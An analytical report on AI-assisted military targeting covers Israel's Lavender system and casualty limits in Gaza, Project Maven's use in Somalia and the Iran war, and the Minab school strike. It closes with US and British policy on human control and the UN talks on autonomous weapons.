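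The method could be accurate on average for a neighbourhood but badly undercount the people in the houses the air force bombs. Suppose 100 houses held ten people each before the war and half the residents left. The estimate is five people per house. But if the 500 who stayed had gathered in 25 houses, each of those would hold 20, leaving the other 75 empty. An air force that strikes when a tracked person is at home will mostly hit occupied houses, where the true number is four times the estimate. If the limit is 15 civilians, officers using the estimate could approve strikes that a head count would have stopped. One officer recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

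He also complained that the calculation was so automatic that it produced fractions of a person. Expected values are normally fractional, so this alone doesn't indicate a fault. Just Security notes that statistics can outperform intelligence reports, as when the Allies used serial numbers to estimate that Germany was building 246 tanks a month. The true figure was 245, and conventional intelligence had estimated 1,400. But the Allies wanted a total for a country, whereas an officer approving a strike needs the number for one building.

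Just Security expects Israel to argue that nothing better was feasible early in the war, and that a rough estimate was preferable to none. That may be true of some strikes, but it is a weak general defence, because Israel had drones watching Gaza around the clock and could have used them to check many of the houses before striking.

The army could have corrected its estimates by counting the dead after each strike. In earlier Gaza wars, intelligence staff checked whether an assassination had succeeded and how many civilians it had killed. According to +972's sources, they stopped doing this for junior targets to save time. Without those checks, the army had little means of knowing whether its statistical approach worked, though one officer said "it has proven itself".

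### Limits on civilian deaths

The casualty limits are better supported than the details of Lavender, because two investigations reported them independently and the military confirmed that its rules had changed. The New York Times figures below are as Ynet reported them:

| Strikes covered | Limit on civilians at risk | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Most strikes in earlier conflicts | 0, sometimes 5, rarely 10 or more | New York Times |
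| Strikes on thousands of targets, including junior militants, from 7 October 2023 | 20 per strike | New York Times |
| Junior militants in the first weeks | 15 or 20 per strike | +972 Magazine |
| Some strikes on senior commanders | More than 100 per strike | Both |
| All strikes together, from 8 October | 500 per day | New York Times |
| Low-priority targets, from November 2023 | Half the earlier limit | New York Times |

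One officer interviewed by +972 recalled that the casualty limit for strikes on junior militants fell from 15 to five after a week, which made it hard to bomb a home with the whole family inside. The officer said the limit then rose again. JTA's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7* adds that the later, stricter rules still allowed more civilian harm than the prewar rules.

The order of 7 October also let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that had normally required a senior commander's approval. In this respect, the limit worked like the American casualty cut-off value. GDN Online reported that the order allowed the air force to attack ordinary fighters at home among relatives and neighbours, instead of only when they were alone outside.

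According to +972's sources, the army applied the casualty limit to all junior militants without weighing each case. The IDF says its procedures require an individual assessment of military advantage and civilian harm, and that it does not make such assessments "categorically". Both claims could be true if officers had to assess each strike but strikes below the limit got no further review. A tired officer with hundreds of names waiting might then have approved any strike below the limit without assessing it.

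The limits applied to each strike and did not cap total civilian deaths in the campaign. If the air force had struck all 37,000 people on Lavender's list and killed 15 civilians each time, 555,000 civilians would have died, which is about a quarter of Gaza's population and far more than were actually killed.

The 500-a-day order limited the total number of people put at risk each day. It would have allowed 25 strikes a day at the limit of 20 people per strike, or many more strikes with fewer people at risk in each. Military sources described the order as a precaution, but Schmitt, the law professor, warned that mid-level officers might have read it as a quota. The military removed it after two days, and nothing in the reports indicates that another cumulative limit replaced it.

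For senior commanders, the reported figures were far higher. A source told +972 that the army authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, a Hamas brigade commander, without knowing exactly where he was. The strike killed him, and a resident recalled about 50 bodies being pulled from the rubble on the first day of a five-day search. AURDIP's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, a reprint of a later +972 investigation, reports at least three major strikes in which the army bombed a wide area above suspected tunnels, killed scores of civilians and missed the intended target. If such strikes have a 50% chance of success and each kills 100 civilians either way, an average of 200 civilians die for each commander killed.

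### How the errors combine

Misidentification counts twice in any weighing of military gain against civilian harm. If the target is not a militant, killing him brings no military advantage, and he is himself another civilian victim. Let p be the probability that he is a militant, and n the number of bystanders the strike would kill. If he is certain to be there and to die, then

expected militants killed = p

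expected civilians killed = n + (1 − p).

Suppose staff expect a strike to kill one militant and five bystanders. The table adds the errors one at a time, starting with the 26% of non-members on the list of 36,700. It then assumes a 20% chance that the target has left, and finally that the house holds twice as many bystanders as staff thought:

| Errors included | Expected militants killed | Expected civilians killed | Civilians per militant |
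|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 5.0 | 5 |
| Some targets are not members | 0.74 | 5.3 | 7 |
| Some targets have also left | 0.59 | 5.2 | 9 |
| There are also twice as many bystanders | 0.59 | 10.2 | 17 |

The expected civilian toll falls slightly in the third row because a civilian listed by mistake also survives if he has left. An officer who compared only the original estimate of five with a limit of 15 would approve the strike without seeing any of this. Even if the number of bystanders doubled to ten, the strike would still be within the limit.

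### Later counts and legal findings

In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reported figures from a classified Israeli military database. The database listed 47,653 people as active members of the armed wings and recorded about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead by May 2025. Gaza's Health Ministry had counted 53,000 deaths by then, so about 17% of the dead were on the military's list.

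Intelligence sources said that the database missed some fighters, including those nobody could identify by name. If twice the recorded number of fighters had died, civilians would still make up 66% of the total. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu claimed in 2024 that the ratio was one civilian to one fighter, which would require about 26,500 dead fighters, three times the recorded number. The military did not dispute the figures at first, but three weeks later it called them incorrect without giving its own.

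This ratio does not measure Lavender's accuracy, because it covers every cause of death in the Health Ministry's count and because correctly identified militants may have been killed along with many relatives. The military could test accuracy more directly by checking how many of Lavender's 37,000 names appear in the database, whose names, according to intelligence sources, came from documents captured from the armed groups.

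Legal critics have focused on how officers reached their decisions. Human Rights Watch argued that scoring a whole population creates a presumption that people are targets, when the law presumes they are civilians. Just Security argued that bombing homes without looking for available evidence of who was inside breached the duty to take feasible precautions. It cited an Israeli commission on the 2002 killing of the Hamas leader Salah Shehade, in which 14 bystanders died. The commission found that the attack might not have gone ahead if the military had put enough resources into examining the expected harm.

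Woodcock and Rehak (2026), a legal scholar and a computer scientist, went further in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* and argued that using such software leads to systematic violations of the law. These are the conclusions of scholars and advocates, not of a court. The International Criminal Court's charges against Netanyahu and the genocide case before the International Court of Justice concern much more than targeting software, and Israel denies the accusations in both. TRT Haber, a Turkish state broadcaster hostile to Israel, summarized a recent +972 investigation in *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*. According to that summary, the Israeli military had examined only about 150 cases by August 2026 and no senior officer had stood trial.

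### Software or orders

On one reading, most of the responsibility for civilian deaths lies with the orders. Commanders chose the cut-off score, decided to attack junior militants at home, raised the casualty limits and shortened the checks. Suppose the air force makes 1,000 strikes from the list of 36,700 names, each killing the person targeted and five bystanders. About 5,264 civilians would die, including 264 people wrongly listed as members. If a perfect list replaced those 264 with real members, civilian deaths would fall by only 5%. Cancelling the 264 strikes would reduce deaths by 30%. A stricter limit that cut the average from five bystanders to one would reduce them by 76%, even with the same list.

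On the other reading, the number of strikes also matters, though that example treats it as fixed. Before the war, officers spent a long time confirming each human target, and the list held a few dozen senior operatives. Permission to risk 20 civilians to kill a junior militant would have made little difference if the army could name hardly any junior militants, but software supplied the names. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in NZ Herald, attributes a higher death toll to the combination of looser limits, faster targeting and doubtful accuracy.

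The military told the Washington Post that, if anything, its tools had reduced civilian harm. Whether that is plausible depends on what the army would have done without them. Lebanon24's *من يختار الأهداف في غزة؟* summarises an opinion article that defends Lavender on the grounds that Israel had hostages to recover and faced pressure to end the war quickly. The article argues that checking everything by hand might have driven the army to less precise methods. TRT Haber's summary offers some support for this. It reports that, 48 hours into the campaign, the chief of staff told the cabinet that the military had hit 1,500 targets, and Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000 and told him to bomb whatever he could. Without a list, an army under that kind of pressure might still have bombed heavily, but it might also have run short of targets it could defend as lawful.

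The timing suggests that the orders came before the heavy reliance on AI. Commanders raised the limit to 20 on the day of the Hamas attack. According to the New York Times, the military ran through its prewar target list within days and then relied heavily on AI. The reported approval to adopt Lavender's results automatically came about two weeks into the war.

The officers disagree about what happened next. One told +972 that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, in which case much of it preceded that approval. Another said that tens of thousands of names from Lavender went into the tracking system some weeks later, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza. If the first officer is right, Lavender probably accounts for much less of the early death toll than is commonly thought. The military's strike files should show which names came from the software and which casualty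 limit applied at the time of each strike.

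## Project Maven in Somalia and in the Iran war

American forces began using AI to look for targets in December 2017, nearly six years before the war in Gaza. Their programme, Project Maven, combines data from drones, satellites, radar and written reports. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that Google was the Pentagon's first technology partner on Maven but left in 2018 after protests about the work. The data company Palantir took over. In 2026 the Pentagon made Palantir's Maven Smart System a permanent programme for the whole military.

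### From a detection to a proposed target

Maven has two main parts. Computer-vision models, trained on large numbers of drone and satellite images, mark objects such as vehicles and people. The Maven Smart System shows these detections on one screen with other intelligence and helps staff turn them into proposed targets. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* describes a video in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the system in March 2026. Stanley said staff had previously moved detections by hand through eight or nine separate systems.

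Each step depends on a different estimate:

| Step | What the software does | What someone has to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks possible people, vehicles or buildings in images | How likely the label is to be right |
| Combining sources | Links images to other intelligence and follows objects over time | Whether the sources concern the same object and err independently |
| Ranking | Puts proposed targets in order | Military value and urgency |
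| Choosing a weapon | Recommends aircraft and munitions | The chance of success, and what else the weapon could be used for |
| Approval | Passes the proposal to officers | Whether the target is lawful and the expected civilian harm excessive |

The fourth step is a form of weapon-target assignment, and Bloomberg described a Maven tool for it in 2024. Collateral damage estimation happens in the last two steps because the expected harm depends on the weapon.

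Ranking targets involves judging their value, even if nobody writes down a number. Staff with time to examine only 100 of 1,000 proposed targets will probably start at the top of the list, so the ranking largely determines which targets a person considers. The weights Maven uses to rank targets are not public.

Claude, a large language model made by the American company Anthropic, did part of this work in the Iran war. Maven and Claude together suggested coordinates and ranked targets, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus. A language model can rank targets without explicit weights, so staff would have to test it to learn what it favours, as Drinkall did with older models in simulated crises.

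### What an accuracy figure covers

The few published accuracy figures for Maven are old and do not cover the version that American forces used over Iran. The first Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30%, and at times below 10%, in new terrain and uncertain conditions. These figures come from a 2026 book by journalist Katrina Manson, cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026). In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts.

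An accuracy of 30%, like the 90% reported for Lavender, is ambiguous. The software might find only 30% of the vehicles in an area, which would matter more to an analyst searching a desert for a convoy. Or only 30% of the objects it marks might be vehicles, which would matter more to an officer who may attack what it marks.

Even a perfect detector would not show whether the people in a vehicle are enemies. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two people and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and his two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim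 and never released the results of a second review.

Maven correctly detected the vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake was the later inference that the vehicle was hostile. A force can attack only what it has found, so better detection gives it more chances to make that mistake.

### Airwars' comparison in Somalia

Maven also reached Somalia in December 2017, at an airbase used by American special forces, who had been fighting al-Shabaab and other insurgents in the country for more than a decade. Developers had first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars.

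The military still keeps secret which strikes Maven assisted. Airwars therefore compared all alleged American strikes in the two years before Maven arrived with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the figures, to which the table adds deaths per strike and the changes:

| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
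| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 times |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

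The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is fairly weak. The shares in the last row correspond to about nine harmful strikes out of 64 and 32 out of 153. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap at least that large roughly a quarter of the time.

The underlying casualty counts are also disputed. In February 2020, US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia, according to The Intercept (2020). The command's internal documents listed seven reports of harm to at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019 alone. Airwars' minimum figures are probably closer to the truth than a count of two, but they depend on reports from areas that outsiders can rarely visit. If local reporting improved between the two periods, that might explain some of the increase.

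### The rules that changed at the same time

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that the Pentagon let lower-ranking commanders authorise strikes without White House approval. Even without Maven, these changes would probably have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each.

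Airwars' figures therefore cannot show whether Maven raised or lowered the number of deaths per strike. If the looser rules alone would have raised it to 0.6, Maven would have reduced it to 0.52. If the rules alone would have left it at 0.39, Maven would have raised it to 0.52. Maven could also have made each strike safer while increasing total deaths by finding more targets.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), the version The Intercept published, concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was critical to protecting civilians, but the Somali figures do not support that claim. They also do not show that Maven caused the increase in civilian deaths, and The Intercept acknowledged that other factors contributed.

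The rules were loosened some months before Maven was introduced, so Airwars' "before" period includes strikes under the looser rules. Counting those months separately would show how much the toll rose before then, although there might be too few strikes to support a firm conclusion. The best evidence would be the Pentagon's own list of strikes that used Maven, compared with strikes under the same rules that did not.

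An investigation by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism gives some support to the rules-based explanation. According to Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*, it examined 884 American and coalition air operations in four countries between 2007 and May 2025, and linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much harm they may accept. It also used Airwars' data, so any flaws in Airwars' counts would affect both studies.

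### More than 1,000 targets in a day

The United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *The Wall Street Journal* put the number at more than 3,000 within days. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to the July Foreign Policy In Focus article, which credits Reuters.

"Supported" could mean that Maven found the target, or only that an officer looked at it on Maven's screen. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports more specifically that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These may not be the same 1,000 targets that American forces hit, and some may already have been listed before Claude suggested them.

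General Michael Kurilla, who ran Central Command until 2025, said in April 2026 that his staff had built a system able to attack more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours. He said that in Afghanistan around 2010, the difficulty of gathering and analysing data had limited the pace of operations. Bloomberg reported that staff used to spend hours preparing a target list, which included checking whether each target fitted the operation's objectives. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of that work in minutes.

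Striking a thousand targets in 24 hours means hitting one every 86 seconds on average. This figure does not measure how long anyone spent checking each target, because staff can prepare a list long before a war starts. They had good reason to do so for buildings that had stood in the same place for years.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites a satellite analysis by Amnesty International, which found that the school was inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

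The reported death tolls differ:

| Source | Total killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 |
| UN and Iranian officials, March | at least 168 | more than 100 under 12 |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | – |
| Bloomberg | more than 150 | at least 123 |

The state media figures come from Cohen (2026), in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. One row has 168 as the total and another has it as the number of children, so somebody may have confused the two. The prosecutor's figure is the most detailed. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, lists the dead as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. By any of these counts, the strike killed at least 100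 children.

The Trump administration at first suggested that Iran was responsible for the school strike. Weapons analysts then identified fragments of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess. An initial American inquiry found that US forces were probably responsible, but the Pentagon had not published its full investigation by October. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended to withhold it at least until after the elections on 3 November. Most of what is known about the investigation's findings therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously to journalists.

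### The note that did not reach the target database

According to these officials, the central failure was in the target data. American intelligence had listed the site as a military facility years earlier. In 2019 an analyst noticed that it had changed and recorded this in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the official database that staff use to develop targets. Analysts reviewed the building several more times, but nobody corrected the database.

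Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* gives a timeline from commercial satellite images. By 2017, the school was walled off from the base and had separate entrances. Images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a public website with photographs of its pupils.

*The New York Times* reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. Signs of a school were visible from space by 2018, so the imagery would probably have shown the error if someone had compared it with the label in the database. The imagery's age alone would therefore not explain the error.

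That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In 2020, Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

At least two later safeguards may also have failed. American doctrine includes target vetting, an optional step in which analysts check the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip this step on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone did it. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that map civilian life around targets, and none of their members reviewed the Minab site, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

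### Whether AI played a part

No published evidence shows that an AI system decided to attack the school or that Maven malfunctioned. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* makes the first point explicitly. David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, said in October that, in his opinion, a human had made the final decision.

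There is some evidence that Maven played a smaller role. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Even if that is correct, Maven may have done little more than pass on the old database entry.

According to officials familiar with the inquiry, some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to flag outdated or conflicting intelligence. This resembles an unusual form of automation bias. The staff apparently took the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound, though Maven may never have been designed to check for such problems.

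Palantir replied that it is "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing showed its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, since the software may have worked as specified while its users misunderstood the specification. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the functions told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies.

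To show that AI contributed to the deaths, investigators would need to establish that a staff working without it would probably have spared the school. This is uncertain, because armies have made such mistakes without AI. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had picked the wrong building, and the military's databases still placed the embassy at its former address. A slower staff working from the same database in 2026 might also have approved the strike on Minab. But it might have had time to look at the football pitch, or drawn up a shorter list of first-day targets that left out the site.

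The UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in two strikes, one at Minab and one at Lamerd that killed 22 people, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission's report is not binding. The White House rejected it and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

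### How an old entry defeats a sound calculation

Suppose an entry in a target database has a 99% chance of being right on the day an analyst makes it, and 2% of the listed buildings pass into civilian use each year. Both figures are invented. Unless someone checks again, the entries become less reliable:

| Years since the last check | Chance the entry is still right | Wrong entries per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
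| 0 | 99% | 10 |
| 1 | 97% | 30 |
| 7 | 86% | about 140 |
| 10 | 81% | about 190 |
| 20 | 66% | about 340 |

If the engagement threshold is 0.9, a seven-year-old entry no longer passes, but a program that still uses 99% for that entry will approve it, however carefully the threshold was chosen. The last two rows are plausible, because some American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. The true rate of change is probably below 2% for airfields and missile silos and higher for ordinary buildings on the edge of a base.

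The error affects both the military value and the casualty estimate, as it does when a person is wrongly listed in Gaza. A former barracks that is still listed as one gets a military value it no longer has, and the casualty estimate includes the civilians around it but not the people inside.

The planning tool, the map and the briefing slide all copy their label from the same database, so their agreement is no further evidence that the old entry is correct. The analyst's 2019 note was the independent evidence that could have corrected it.

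### What a faster tempo does to checking

Suppose 50 analysts each have ten hours to check a target list, which gives them 500 hours in total. They can spend 30 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, but only six minutes on each of 5,000. If 1% of targets are wrong, a 30-minute check catches 80% of the errors and a six-minute check catches 30%, the results are:

| Targets | Time per target | Wrong targets on the list | Wrong targets left after checking |
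|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 minutes | 10 | 2 |
| 5,000 | 6 minutes | 50 | 35 |

The list is five times as long, but more than 17 times as many errors get through. A commander who expected errors to rise in proportion to strikes would expect ten errors. To keep errors from rising faster than strikes, a force that uses software to generate targets faster would need to increase its checking capacity at the same rate. The Pentagon had instead cut the staff responsible for civilian protection.

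Speed sometimes justifies a shorter check. A mobile missile launcher may fire or drive away within minutes, so a long check could lead to deaths. A building doesn't move, so checking it in the weeks before a war takes only staff time. If one in 100 listed buildings is now civilian, a strike on one would kill 20 people, and a one-hour check catches 80% of these cases, then each check saves 0.16 lives on average, or about one life for every six hours of work.

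Some of this checking could be automated. Targeting experts have suggested comparing every target with public sources such as Google Maps and sending mismatches to a person. Such a program might well have flagged a school with its own website. If it wrongly flagged 5% of valid targets, a list of 1,000 would produce about 50 unnecessary reviews, which a staff could easily handle. The case for more AI is good here, provided that staff know what the program does and doesn't check.

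### American policy on who initiates an attack

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the document, and NDTV republished its account. According to the doctrine, humans currently initiate actions, but in future systems "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also states that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

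These passages are in a new chapter on the future of targeting, so they do not authorise anyone to use such a system now. The document warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law and the rules of engagement, and expands its guidance on reducing civilian harm. It also says decisions made with AI require clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

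Moving officers from initiating attacks to monitoring them would still be a large change, because an attack would go ahead if nobody had time to examine it, as in the Patriot's automatic mode. An error like the one at Minab would be particularly hard to stop, because an officer who saw only the database entry would see nothing wrong.

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is the 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation. Lyngaas reported in May 2026 that this version was still in effect. In June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until around September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons.

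The directive concerns weapons and covers software that only proposes targets in much less detail. A drone that selected and attacked its own targets would need a review under it, but that requirement would not cover a program that ranked 1,000 targets for an officer to approve, even though the program could have more influence on who dies.

The Pentagon says that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in the spring of 2026, "AI is not making lethal decisions." This may accurately describe who gives the order, but it leaves out how many of the AI's proposals officers reject, how long they spend on each, and whether they see the evidence behind it.

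Anthropic supplied Claude for classified work, including operations in Iran, but argued that the technology was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Its dispute with the Pentagon went to court. Requiring a human to make the final decision would not have prevented the strike on Minab if, as Petraeus believes, a human approved it.

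### Questions from Congress and critics

Soon after the strike, Democrats in Congress asked whether AI had been partly at fault. By October more than 70 of them had written to Hegseth about civilian casualties in Iran. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand called the delay in releasing the Minab report "disgraceful". The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. The Senate's draft also seeks the report's release.

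Witnesses told Congress at a September hearing that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In *Questions for Congress*, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) urged members to press officials on how they use AI for targeting and what protects civilians from its errors. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought the Minab inquiry should examine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output based on it.

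The House bill would also extend the Pentagon's AI policy, which is aimed at weapons, to software that influences planning, target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to attack. That would cover most of what Maven does, though the effect would depend on what the extended policy required.

The Foreign Policy In Focus article went further and proposed a "civilian stop rule". If there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the rule would suspend use of the AI system in similar missions until an independent review had examined the data and the approval process. The rule is based on a software engineering practice in which a team stops releasing new versions once a service has failed too often.

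A suspension could backfire if staff returned to a slower method based on the same faulty database. For an error like Minab's, it would be more useful to suspend strikes on fixed sites with old database entries until someone had rechecked them. But the proposal is right that lessons need to reach the people still choosing targets. Cohen reported in July that Central Command had restricted what investigators learned in interviews to a handful of officers while strikes on Iran continued. The Defense Intelligence Agency had also not done the usual final review of the intelligence. A US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, but one of Cohen's anonymous sources said the two could have taken place together.

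### British policy and the UN talks

Britain's policy is similar to the American one. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, published in 2022, the Ministry of Defence required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like "appropriate" in the American directive, "context-appropriate" lets the ministry decide how much involvement each context needs. In 2023 a House of Lords committee criticised the government for having no working definition of an autonomous weapon. Without one, it is difficult to tell which systems a promise about such weapons covers.

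States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In the week of 18 November 2026 they met to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so one government can block an agreement. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has called lethal autonomous weapons "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant" and wants them banned.

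Even a strict treaty might not affect Maven. According to The Intercept, the definition under discussion covers only a single system that both selects and strikes a target. Maven proposes targets, a person approves them, and a separate missile carries out the attack. A government could therefore obey the treaty while software found the targets, ranked them and recommended the weapons, as long as an officer approved each strike.
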